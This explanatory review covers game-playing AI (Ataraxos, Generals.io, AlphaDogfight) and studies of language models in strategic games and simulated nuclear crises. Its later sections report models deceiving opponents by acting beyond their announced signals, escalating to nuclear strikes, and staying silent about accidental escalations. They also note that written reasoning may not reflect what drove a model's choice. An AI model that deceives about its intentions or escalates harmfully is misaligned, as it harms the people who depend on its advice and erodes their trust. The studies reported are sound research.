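Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and wins mainly by capturing the enemy's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, whereas a player in Texas hold'em poker can hold only 1,326 different hands. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash reached the top three on the online platform Gravon in 2022. However, its opponents did not know they were playing a program, and most of the best players had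 left the site by then.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego. It learned only from self-play. To keep the two sides from cycling through counter-strategies, the training program pulled the policy towards random moves, then gradually weakened that pull while making smaller updates. When the team weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast, then stopped learning and became easy to exploit.

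When it is Ataraxos's turn to move, it goes through these steps:

1. The belief network generates many possible arrangements of the enemy's hidden pieces, with the likelier ones coming up more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward up to 40 moves from some of these arrangements, using its policy network for both sides.
3. The value network judges the positions at the end, and the program averages its estimates for each candidate move.
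4. The program shifts its original probabilities a little towards the moves that did well, and draws its move at random from the result.

All of this takes a little over a second, less than a human player usually needs. On Elo, the rating scale that chess players use, Ataraxos scored 2,218 with its full search and 2,095 with no search. Its rating fell to 1,733 when the search could depart freely from the policy network's probabilities. Sokota and colleagues explain that such a search exploits quirks of the program's own network that other opponents do not share. When they replaced the belief network with guesses based on an opponent who moves at random, the rating was 2,148, so more than half of the gain from searching seems to have come from estimating the hidden pieces well.

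In July 2025 the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a fellow veteran calls the best player ever. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, had three weeks to look for weaknesses between games, and earned extra money for each win or draw. That August, attendees at the world championship played 40 games against it and won two. These results are strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than people, but weaker evidence that nobody can find a trick that beats it, since even three weeks allowed Niemeijer only 20 attempts.

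The final training runs took a week on 16 graphics chips for the main networks and four days on four chips for the belief network, and cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million. These figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments, but an army would not need a big technology company's budget to train a similar system for a game.

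The method does not depend on Stratego. It also beat three champions at a shorter version of the game. In that version, Niemeijer lost 26–21 with three draws to the policy network alone, then 31–14 with five draws when it could also search, even though he had practised against it by then. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used a different search to beat the best people at Fog of War chess, in which each player sees only part of the board.

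### Generals.io

In the online game Generals.io, both players move at once, every half-second, instead of taking turns as in Stratego. Most of the map is hidden from them. Each player grows an army by taking territory and tries to capture the enemy's base, called the general. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops, so a good player can tell whether the enemy is expanding or massing for an attack.

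Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy network for a week on four graphics chips. At the hourly price implied by the Ataraxos estimate, the run would cost about $1,750, though these chips are a newer model and the team's other experiments used more than four times as much computing. The agent received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no credit for taking land or building troops. An earlier program from the same university began by imitating 16,320 human games. Charles University's *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* attributes this choice to the difficulty of learning on a small budget. An untrained program that moves at random almost never captures a general, so it almost never wins and has little to learn from. To avoid this problem, the new agent's training started with the two generals between two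 and six squares apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved.

Training also kept the agent from changing strategy abruptly by removing the incentive for large updates. If the network played a move with probability 0.30 and the move went better than expected, the training objective gave no extra reward for raising that probability above 0.36, a 20 per cent increase, in a single round.

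The agent picks a move without search in about 32 milliseconds, on a laptop with no graphics chip. In two months on the public ladder it ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18, in ordinary ladder games rather than an arranged match. The second result is much less certain than the first, because a player has about a 3 per cent chance of beating an equal opponent by 14 or more wins over 50 games.

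This agent seems to have developed something like a belief network, though nobody built one into it. One attention head, a small component of its neural network, puts more weight on some areas of the map than on others. When the armies had met but the enemy's base was still hidden, the area with the most weight contained the base on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. Straka and colleagues did not show that the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

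### From AlphaDogfight to uncrewed fighters

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other using only guns. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. It won with head-on gun attacks, firing as the two aircraft closed. American pilots learn to avoid these attacks because the aircraft could collide. If both jets fly at 450 knots, the distance between them shrinks by about 1,500 feet every second.

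The win by Heron's program reflects the rules of the contest and fast, accurate aiming more than courage. The simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, which no pilot knows in a real fight. Neither the program nor the pilot could die in the simulator, but the pilot had habits from real flights, where a collision kills, while the program had only the simulator's score to guide it.

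DARPA then put similar software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. The software first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a pilot, coming within 2,000 feet. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not say who won. The team needed 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software to get that far. This suggests that a program that already flies well in simulation still needs a lot of work before it can fly a real aircraft.

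By 2026 the emphasis had moved from duels to uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters. The US Air Force is testing two, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which both first flew in 2025. In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew with mission software from another company, Collins Aerospace, that carried out commands from a person on the ground. In Sweden in 2025, Saab let software from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen fighter through practice missile engagements, and the software signalled to the pilot aboard when to fire. The Air Force says that people will still decide whether to use weapons. None of these programmes yet relies on a machine that taught itself to dogfight to choose on its own whom to shoot.

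### What differs from human players, and what does not

These programs play differently from people, and their objective explains much of the difference. Payne had expected machines to differ because they did not evolve. Ataraxos accepts an early draw if it would probably lose by playing on, and when it is losing it stalls and harasses so much that some players find it rude. A person could do the same, but most good players have opinions about what is boring, reckless or disrespectful, and Ataraxos's score did not include them.

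Machines and people also differ in how well they randomize their choices. Players found Ataraxos's arrangements less predictable than human ones and its pieces harder to identify from how they moved. Strong human players vary their play too, since opponents can exploit predictable play in Stratego, but people are bad at being random, as the guessing game with the chimpanzees suggested.

The programs also do not get frightened or tired. Gabriele Farina, one of the developers of Ataraxos, says in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that a person may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, whereas the program does not overreact and so reveals nothing. Sokota and colleagues spread the match over three weeks partly to limit Niemeijer's fatigue, and the Generals.io agent played more than a thousand rated games at all hours without tiring. The drawback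 is that neither program learned during its matches, while Niemeijer could change his approach after every game.

The difference that matters most for war may be how Ataraxos treats its opponent. Its belief network learned from its own games, so it estimates what pieces another Ataraxos would have in that position. It does not model Niemeijer himself, such as whether he is cautious or angry, or what he believes about the program. In a game such as the depot raid, the attacker can play safely without such a model, because equilibrium play guarantees $\tfrac23$ on average whatever the defender does. But if the defender guarded North every time, an attacker who noticed would win 1 on every raid, while the equilibrium player would still average only $\tfrac23$.

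These programs also use many tactics familiar from human play, such as bluffing, feinting and giving up material for information. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes several humanlike decisions by DeepNash in a game where information can be worth more than pieces. In Generals.io, expanding too fast leaves an army too thin to defend its land, and the agent must deal with that as a human general would. No one taught the programs these ideas, which follow from the problem itself. This supports the view that the task shapes a decision at least as much as whether the decision-maker is human or machine.

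AlphaGo's policy network suggests moves from patterns in past games and its search plays them out, much as Klein's fire commanders recognised a situation and imagined their response to it. However, the program compares many moves instead of taking the first that works. Klein's lieutenant could not explain his order to leave the burning house, and Ataraxos cannot explain its moves either. Dutchcowboys' *AI kan nu inschatten wat jij op je Stratego-bord hebt staan* lists this as a shortcoming that the program's developers still have to fix.

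### Rules, a score and a simulator

Besides fixed rules and a score, self-play needs a simulator fast enough to play an enormous number of games. Sokota and colleagues expect their method to help with problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Ataraxos trained on 163 million games. If a simulation of the fight for the coast road took one minute, one computer would need about 310 years to run it that many times. A large computing centre could run many simulations at once, so the time needed would depend on how much money was available.

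Accuracy is harder to achieve. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 recorded games of Generals.io, and every square matched the real game after every turn. No one can check a simulated war that way. Air combat comes closest, because engineers know how aircraft and missiles fly, and this helps explain why AI has come further there than in most other kinds of fighting. The crew of the mobile launcher can do things that no programmer thought of, such as parking it inside a school. A program gets no practice against moves missing from its simulator, even if it has learned to beat every move the simulator contains.

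Even with a perfect simulator, choosing the score would be a problem. A player wins at Stratego by capturing a flag, but in war someone has to decide how many points a destroyed launcher is worth against a dead civilian or a lost chance of a ceasefire, and the system will be trained to maximise exactly that score. When Payne's ministers changed their minds after the neighbour paraded their sailors, the system would have needed a new score and more training.

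Equilibrium play is guaranteed to be safe only in a game between two players where one side's gain is the other's loss, and wars usually aren't like that. The port's owner and the neighbour both lose if the quarrel brings in a powerful ally, and both might gain from a deal. The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and break alliances, is closer to war in this respect. Clubic reports that Cicero, a program by the technology company Meta, reached the top tenth of players in an online Diplomacy league, but that its creator called it human-level rather than superhuman. Playing against copies of itself could not teach Cicero how to talk to people, so Meta also gave it a language model.

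## How language models reason about opponents

Current language models often choose moves without the separate search program and position-scoring network that Cicero used. Given the rules of a game, or a description of the occupied port, they write out some reasoning and then name a move.

### From predicted text to a move

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of human writing. The model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. Tracking what an insulted minister in a memoir wants and believes makes the minister's next action easier to predict, so a model that learns to predict text also learns some skill at inferring people's goals and beliefs.

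Next, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Each company has its own guidelines for these judgements. The model also attempts problems with checkable answers, many of them in mathematics and programming, and training reinforces the correct attempts. This resembles self-play, except that the score usually comes from a known solution instead of a win over an opponent.

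When someone asks the finished model for a move, it writes its reasoning a word at a time, each word depending on everything before it, and then the answer. Software normally draws each word at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens them by turning each probability $p_i$ into

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If a model gives "cooperate" a probability of 0.7 and "defect" 0.3, sampling at a temperature of 1 keeps those probabilities, while a temperature of 0.5 raises "cooperate" to 0.84. The attacker in the depot raid chose probabilities that the defender could not exploit, whereas the model's 0.7 reflects whatever its training made likely.

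A language model can pick up human habits at any stage of training, provided that people wrote them down or rewarded them. Novels and diplomatic cables are full of revenge, reassurance and saving face, and the people who judge a model's answers may well favour a cooperative tone. The model does not acquire the motives behind these habits, or the skill that experts never put into words, such as much of what Klein's fire commanders recognised at a glance. It also learns from writing on game theory, which describes how a perfectly rational player would act, though people seldom act that way. Either the habits or the theory can shape its choices.

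### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but in a repeated game the other player can retaliate.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In six of them, a model from OpenAI and one from Google played against each other and ten classic programs, such as tit for tat, which copies its opponent's last move. Each tournament had five phases, and after each one, strategies that had scored well gained copies at the expense of the rest. The models gave a short rationale before every move, almost 32,000 in all.

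After every round the match ended with a fixed probability $p$, which the models knew. Against an opponent who cooperates until betrayed and then defects forever, constant cooperation earns $3/p$ on average, and constant defection earns $5+(1-p)/p$. The two are equal at $p=\tfrac12$. With a 10 per cent chance of ending, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14, but at 75 per cent cooperation is worth 4 and defection 5.3. The newer pair of models cooperated at these rates:

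| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini adapted to the short game, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini grew from two copies to 16 out of 24, and GPT-4o mini died out. Their average scores were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points a move, so GPT-4o mini's elimination was partly due to a reproduction rule that Payne and Alloui-Cros designed to magnify small differences.

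In all seven of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's. The last tournament also included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and the models in it differed most in how they treated an opponent who had just exploited them. Claude cooperated on the next move 62.6 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3 per cent and Gemini 9.1 per cent. The two researchers call these patterns "strategic fingerprints", but they ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old.

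They also argue that the models were reasoning and not just remembering, because random match lengths and unfamiliar opponents make a memorised answer less useful. This is only partly convincing. Textbooks on the subject teach that cooperation pays when the future is long and fails when it is short, so Gemini may have applied a lesson it had read. The game also did not demand much sophistication. In the 10 per cent tournament with the newer models, a simple program that estimated which of four types of opponent it faced grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini reached three and Gemini stayed at two.

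### Games of war and peace

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave four newer models a barer choice. In each period, every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome is to attack a peaceful opponent, then comes mutual peace, then mutual attack, and the worst is to be attacked while doing nothing. Each game could last ten periods, but in the baseline the models knew only that the number was unknown. The other versions each changed one thing, by adding a third player, announcing that there were exactly ten periods, or letting the players post public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, making 320 games. The share that ended in war was:

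| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The known end date led to war in every game through what game theorists call backward induction. A rational player attacks in period ten because there is no future to protect. Both players can foresee this, so keeping the peace in period nine gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first, when 60 of the 80 games ended. Several models wrote out this argument step by step. People in laboratory experiments commonly cooperate until near the end of such games, so the models followed the theory more closely here than people do.

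With a third player, each has two possible attackers to worry about, and most of the wars began with at least two players attacking at once. First-period wars fell from 51 in the baseline to 33 with messages, even though the players chose simultaneously and could read messages only in later periods. Each version had only one war after the first period. Knowing that they could exchange messages seems to have made the models more peaceful, regardless of what they later wrote. Chupilkin attributes the calming effect to reassurance and informal rules, and GPT-5 did propose that anyone planning to attack should announce it one period ahead.

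The differences between models are harder to interpret. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without assigning them numbers and did not tell the models whether payoffs add up over the periods, so they may have been solving different problems. Claude Sonnet wrote of a stream of good outcomes that an attack would cut off, while GPT-5 wrote that attacking guarantees avoiding the worst outcome. Still, models from the same company do not always behave alike. GPT-4o mini cooperated even when doing so was ruinous, while GPT-5 was the most warlike of the four, though in a different game.

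### Whether the written reasoning explains the move

A model's written reasoning can shape its move, because each word it writes changes the probabilities of the words that follow. But the reasoning can also be a plausible explanation for a move that had other causes.

Payne and Alloui-Cros asked the models for their reasoning before their move, and found that the two were correlated. In the tournament with a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time when its rationale mentioned how long the match might last, and 81.6 per cent when it didn't. The researchers take this as a sign that the reasoning influenced the moves, but a tense point in the match could have prompted both the remark and the defection. Other rationales supported the move poorly. In the 75 per cent tournament, GPT-4o mini noted that the match would probably end at once and gave this as one reason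 to build trust.

Chupilkin's instructions listed the fields in the order action, message, reasoning. A model that fills them in that order has already chosen its action when it writes its reasoning, unless it reasoned privately beforehand. He warns against treating the written reasoning as a view of the model's thinking, but he also describes it as an argument written just before the action, which the order of the fields does not support.

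To test whether a model's written reasoning determines its move, researchers could change the reasoning, leave everything else alone, and see whether the move changes too. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses only the moves, because written reasoning does not always reflect behaviour. People cannot always explain their decisions either. Klein's fire lieutenant, for example, ordered his crew out without knowing why. But an officer given written reasons for a recommended strike should treat them as considerations to check, since they may not be why the software recommended it.

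### The beauty contest

The economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. In the laboratory version, everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to a fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. If they all work that out and choose 33, the best choice is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 15 and eventually to 0, where nobody gains by changing their number.

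People stop reasoning early in the two-thirds game. Their average guess in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment was 36.73, so the winning number was about 24.5. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models 16 published versions of the game, 50 times each, with a description of the supposed opponents each time. The models' average guesses in Nagel's two-thirds game ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*. When the target was half the average, people averaged about 27, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.72 and Meta's Llama averaged 2.00.

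HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes that the models often lose by playing too cleverly. Suppose one model joins nine people who average 27 in the half-the-average game, and makes its average guess:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model's guess | 12.72 | 2.00 |
| Group average | 25.57 | 24.50 |
| Winning number | 12.79 | 12.25 |
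| Distance from winning | 0.07 | 10.25 |

Llama loses to anyone who guesses between 3 and 22, because it guesses as if the others had reasoned almost all the way to zero. Claude also guesses far lower than people do, but its guess is almost exactly right. Guessing lower than people is a mistake only when the guess is more than about one step below theirs.

The models adjusted to their opponents, guessing near 0 against game theorists and much higher against first-year students. With only two players, the lower guess always wins, because two-thirds of the average lies below the midpoint between the guesses. Zero therefore can't lose. Dolan reports that no model explained this correctly. Many people also missed it in the original experiment, where only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of the audience at academic conferences chose zero.

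*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports the opposite result, with model players reasoning at most one step, less than people usually do. Model size may explain the conflict. In the Llama family, the smallest models guessed as high as people or higher, while the largest guessed close to zero.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models against recorded human games of several rounds, showing each model the averages from earlier rounds. More capable models clearly did not win more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 won most often, in 17 per cent of sessions, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 16 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 per cent and Qwen3-4B, a tiny model, won 9 per cent. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, won more often than all three of OpenAI's newer reasoning models. Without the group sizes, we cannot tell whether 17 per cent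 is good, since it would be poor among three players and excellent among twenty.

Huang and colleagues measured how far a model's first guesses would have to shift, on average, to match the human ones. The distance was 19.1 points for Claude Opus 5 and 34.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second figure is about what a model would score by always guessing zero when the human guesses average 35. Training on problems with known solutions may push some models towards the textbook answer, though nobody has isolated that cause.

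All these comparisons use records of people playing each other, but people play differently when they know they face a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which more people chose zero against language models than against other people, mostly because they expected the models to reason their way to zero. A very low guess is therefore no longer a mistake against those players.

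### Rock-paper-scissors

A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average. To do better, the player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves. Wang and colleagues compared 411 people with four language models, each playing 300-round games against the same 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern in 90% of rounds, and others looked for patterns in the player's moves.

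Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against opponents that followed fixed patterns. Their advantage came mostly from finding the patterns sooner, since people who kept playing ended with similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, got worse as the game went on. Neither people nor models could exploit the most complicated pattern.

Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to find short programs that predicted each player's next move. The best simple program for predicting people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for the Gemini models counted what the opponent played after each of its own previous moves. Suppose a bot usually follows rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. It plays all three equally often, so only the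 second kind of count reveals the cycle. Wang and colleagues present these programs as hypotheses about average players, and an expert might keep better track of an opponent's moves.

Unlike Ataraxos, the language models adjusted to their particular opponent. But none of the programs fitted to the models' or people's play allowed for an opponent who was modelling them in return, and both the models and the people did worse against bots that looked for patterns in their play. A garrison commander who studies how the port's owner chooses its raids is that kind of opponent.

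### Knowing how people play

Language models reason about opponents partly as people do and partly differently, and the balance depends on the task and the model. They reciprocate, reassure and hold grudges in ways familiar from human writing. They are better than ordinary people at keeping track of an opponent's moves, and they follow textbook strategic reasoning to its conclusion where people would stop. Models differ most in how well they judge how far real opponents will depart from textbook play, and one can be nearly perfect at this while another is very poor.

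Language models can often describe how people play even when their own choices differ from people's. Huang and colleagues tested models on the opening move in nine game settings. They had each model play many times, and also asked it to describe how a population of people would choose. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's own choices were on average 24.9 points from the human ones, while its description was 6.5 points away. For Claude Opus 5 the distances were 26.7 and 8.9. The leading general-purpose models' own answers also varied less than people's, with 53 to 70 per cent of the human spread across games and surveys.

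So a planner who wants to know how the garrison's commander might respond to a raid would probably do better to ask a model for the range of ways commanders respond, and how often they choose each one, than to ask it to play the commander. But the evidence for this comes from games in which thousands of people faced the same simple rules, and there is no comparable record of garrison commanders' decisions.

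## Language models and human experts in simulated crises

Researchers have no large record of leaders' decisions in nuclear crises, so they use wargames. The players act as commanders or ministers in an invented crisis, and the organisers tell them what follows from each decision. Since 2024, researchers have also given such crises to language models.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran some of the first of these games. In each game, copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing up to three actions a day from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden, and most escalated even when the scenario began without conflict. In rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The worst model was a version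 of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Newer models have since replaced all five. No people played the same game, so the results could not show whether the models escalated more than people would have.

### Expert teams and simulated teams

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis. They recruited 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president on a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats were crowding a US carrier group. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation. In the first move, the team set the rules for opening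 fire and decided how far to trust a new AI defence system. By the second move, the system had fired and killed Chinese fishermen, and the team chose a response from options that included diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and attack.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o went through the same two moves 80 times in each version of the experiment. A single model wrote the whole discussion among six team members, whose ages and careers resembled those of the real participants, and then recorded the team's choices.

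The two moves offered 21 possible actions. A statistical test found no difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human experts chose 16 of them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, such a test can miss moderate differences. The count also gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was 23 percentage points more likely than either of the other models to order fire on the Chinese vessels. It was also 17 points more likely to give that order when its instructions included the president's priorities than when they did not, even though the third priority was to avoid escalation.

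The models were more aggressive than the experts in some respects and less in others. In the first move, all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI system pick targets for a person to approve. After the shooting, all three more often chose to increase weapons production. Lamparth and colleagues calculated an overall score by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. Longer simulated discussions raised the score, bringing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level and pushing GPT-4o above it. But in the second move, the researchers counted only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory, and classed gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive. They call this classification subjective and use it only for comparison. Payne's later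 summary, that the study found the models "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, overstates these results.

The discussions differed more clearly. Simulated players usually made one short statement each and agreed with one another, even when instructed to disagree, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". The researchers then described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the teams' choices.

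They did not establish why. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all six parts. If it applies one pattern of sensible official behaviour to all of them, a label may change how the characters talk without changing what they decide. Human teams did seem to have a lasting temperament. Those that were aggressive in the first move were aggressive in the second 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those that had been restrained. The gap was almost as wide for GPT-4, but less than half as wide for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

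A staff officer planning to retake the port might ask a model to play a reckless garrison commander and then a cautious one. Models like these could play both commanders in much the same way, leaving the officer prepared for only one kind of opponent.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's 2026 simulation used much newer models and had them play against each other for longer. In each game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

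In each turn a model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would do (the action), which could differ from the signal. Both sides committed before either saw the other's choice. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, an idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw descriptions of the rungs without numbers. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game.

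The table counts each model's 14 appearances, including both sides when it played itself, but leaves those games out of the wins.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Threatened cities or went higher | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

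In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the tactical rung of the ladder, a nuclear strike on a military target. The ladder ranks a threat against cities above such a strike, so this figure includes games in which a side only made the threat. Payne notes that three times a side threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so actual use may have been slightly less common.

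Individual turns look less extreme than whole games. Payne counts 28 choices at the tactical rung or above that were followed by another turn, which showed the opponent's response. Even if both sides also reached that rung on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 choices, or 11 per cent. Opponents de-escalated after only four of the 28 (14 per cent), though Payne's other counts put the rate at 18 or 25 per cent.

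Claude was the most skilful deceiver. At lower levels of escalation its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but once it reached the nuclear levels it usually did more than it had announced. None of its opponents adjusted, although each could see a record of the last five turns. Each model kept its habits whether it played the leader profiled as cautious or the one profiled as unpredictable.

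### Why nobody gave ground

Eight of the 30 rungs were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Losing models sometimes fought less hard, but the mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up 7 per cent of choices.

Payne suggests that training may make it easier for a model to learn escalation than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave the models little reason to concede. A side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and a side could win only by gaining territory or being ahead at the end. The stories also discouraged concessions. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down, and in another, success required "decisive nuclear action".

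But this doesn't explain everything. The models also had information showing that they were risking nuclear war, and a losing leader who cared about that might have tried a symbolic gesture. No model made one in 658 choices. People never played this game, so we don't know how often they would have made one.

### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint. It announced moderate actions, carried them out and lost every game against the other models. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. GPT-5.2 often described its own difficulty correctly but did not change its approach.

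When the scenario set a time limit, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games and reached the tactical rung in all eight. In one, the two sides were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and used a tactical nuclear weapon, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". In another, Claude led by 3.98 points with two turns left and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to follow up a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

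Payne also describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but his main example is weak. On turn 19 of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 launched several tactical strikes after two turns of milder action, while Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. However, GPT-5.2's signal for that turn matched the strikes it chose, so the sequence looks more like a late change of policy than a planned deception.

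Payne's explanation for the change is that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation instead of an absolute ban, and that the certainty of defeat was enough to cross it. Even then, the model chose military targets and avoided cities to limit the damage. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can verify this explanation.

The evidence for the reversal itself is also limited. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its 12 games, they would divide at least this unevenly between the two groups about 6 per cent of the time. Payne also changed more than the deadline. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. In two of the four stories with a deadline, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike or overthrow the government. Either the deadline or the greater danger could have provoked GPT-5.2.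 The minerals game favours the deadline explanation, since the country's survival was not at stake. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the nuclear-strike story without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those rounds are the right comparison, but he does not include them among his nine open-ended games.

### Accidents

At nuclear rungs, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing an action with one that was one to three rungs higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

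Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began by accident after choices by GPT-5.2. In one case it had chosen a final warning, one rung below all-out war. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes against Gemini, and the accident raised this choice by three rungs, the most the rules allowed. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the enemy was about to strike. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* describes the accidents as models exceeding what their own reasoning called for, but the simulation generated them at random.

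After an accidental escalation, the models chose how to respond. The instructions prompted them to consider telling the other side that the escalation was unintended, but no model ever did, and opponents assumed it was deliberate. Payne compares this assumption to the human habit, described by Jervis, of blaming an enemy's character for what circumstances caused. The assumption was often reasonable, because accidents were fairly unlikely on any one turn and models often exceeded their signals on purpose. Keeping silent was more dangerous, since an explanation carried no penalty and might have worked.

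### The same decisions as single questions

A far larger study found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios by international relations experts to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. Half the scenarios were about escalation. In these, the model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and could choose to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers and threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

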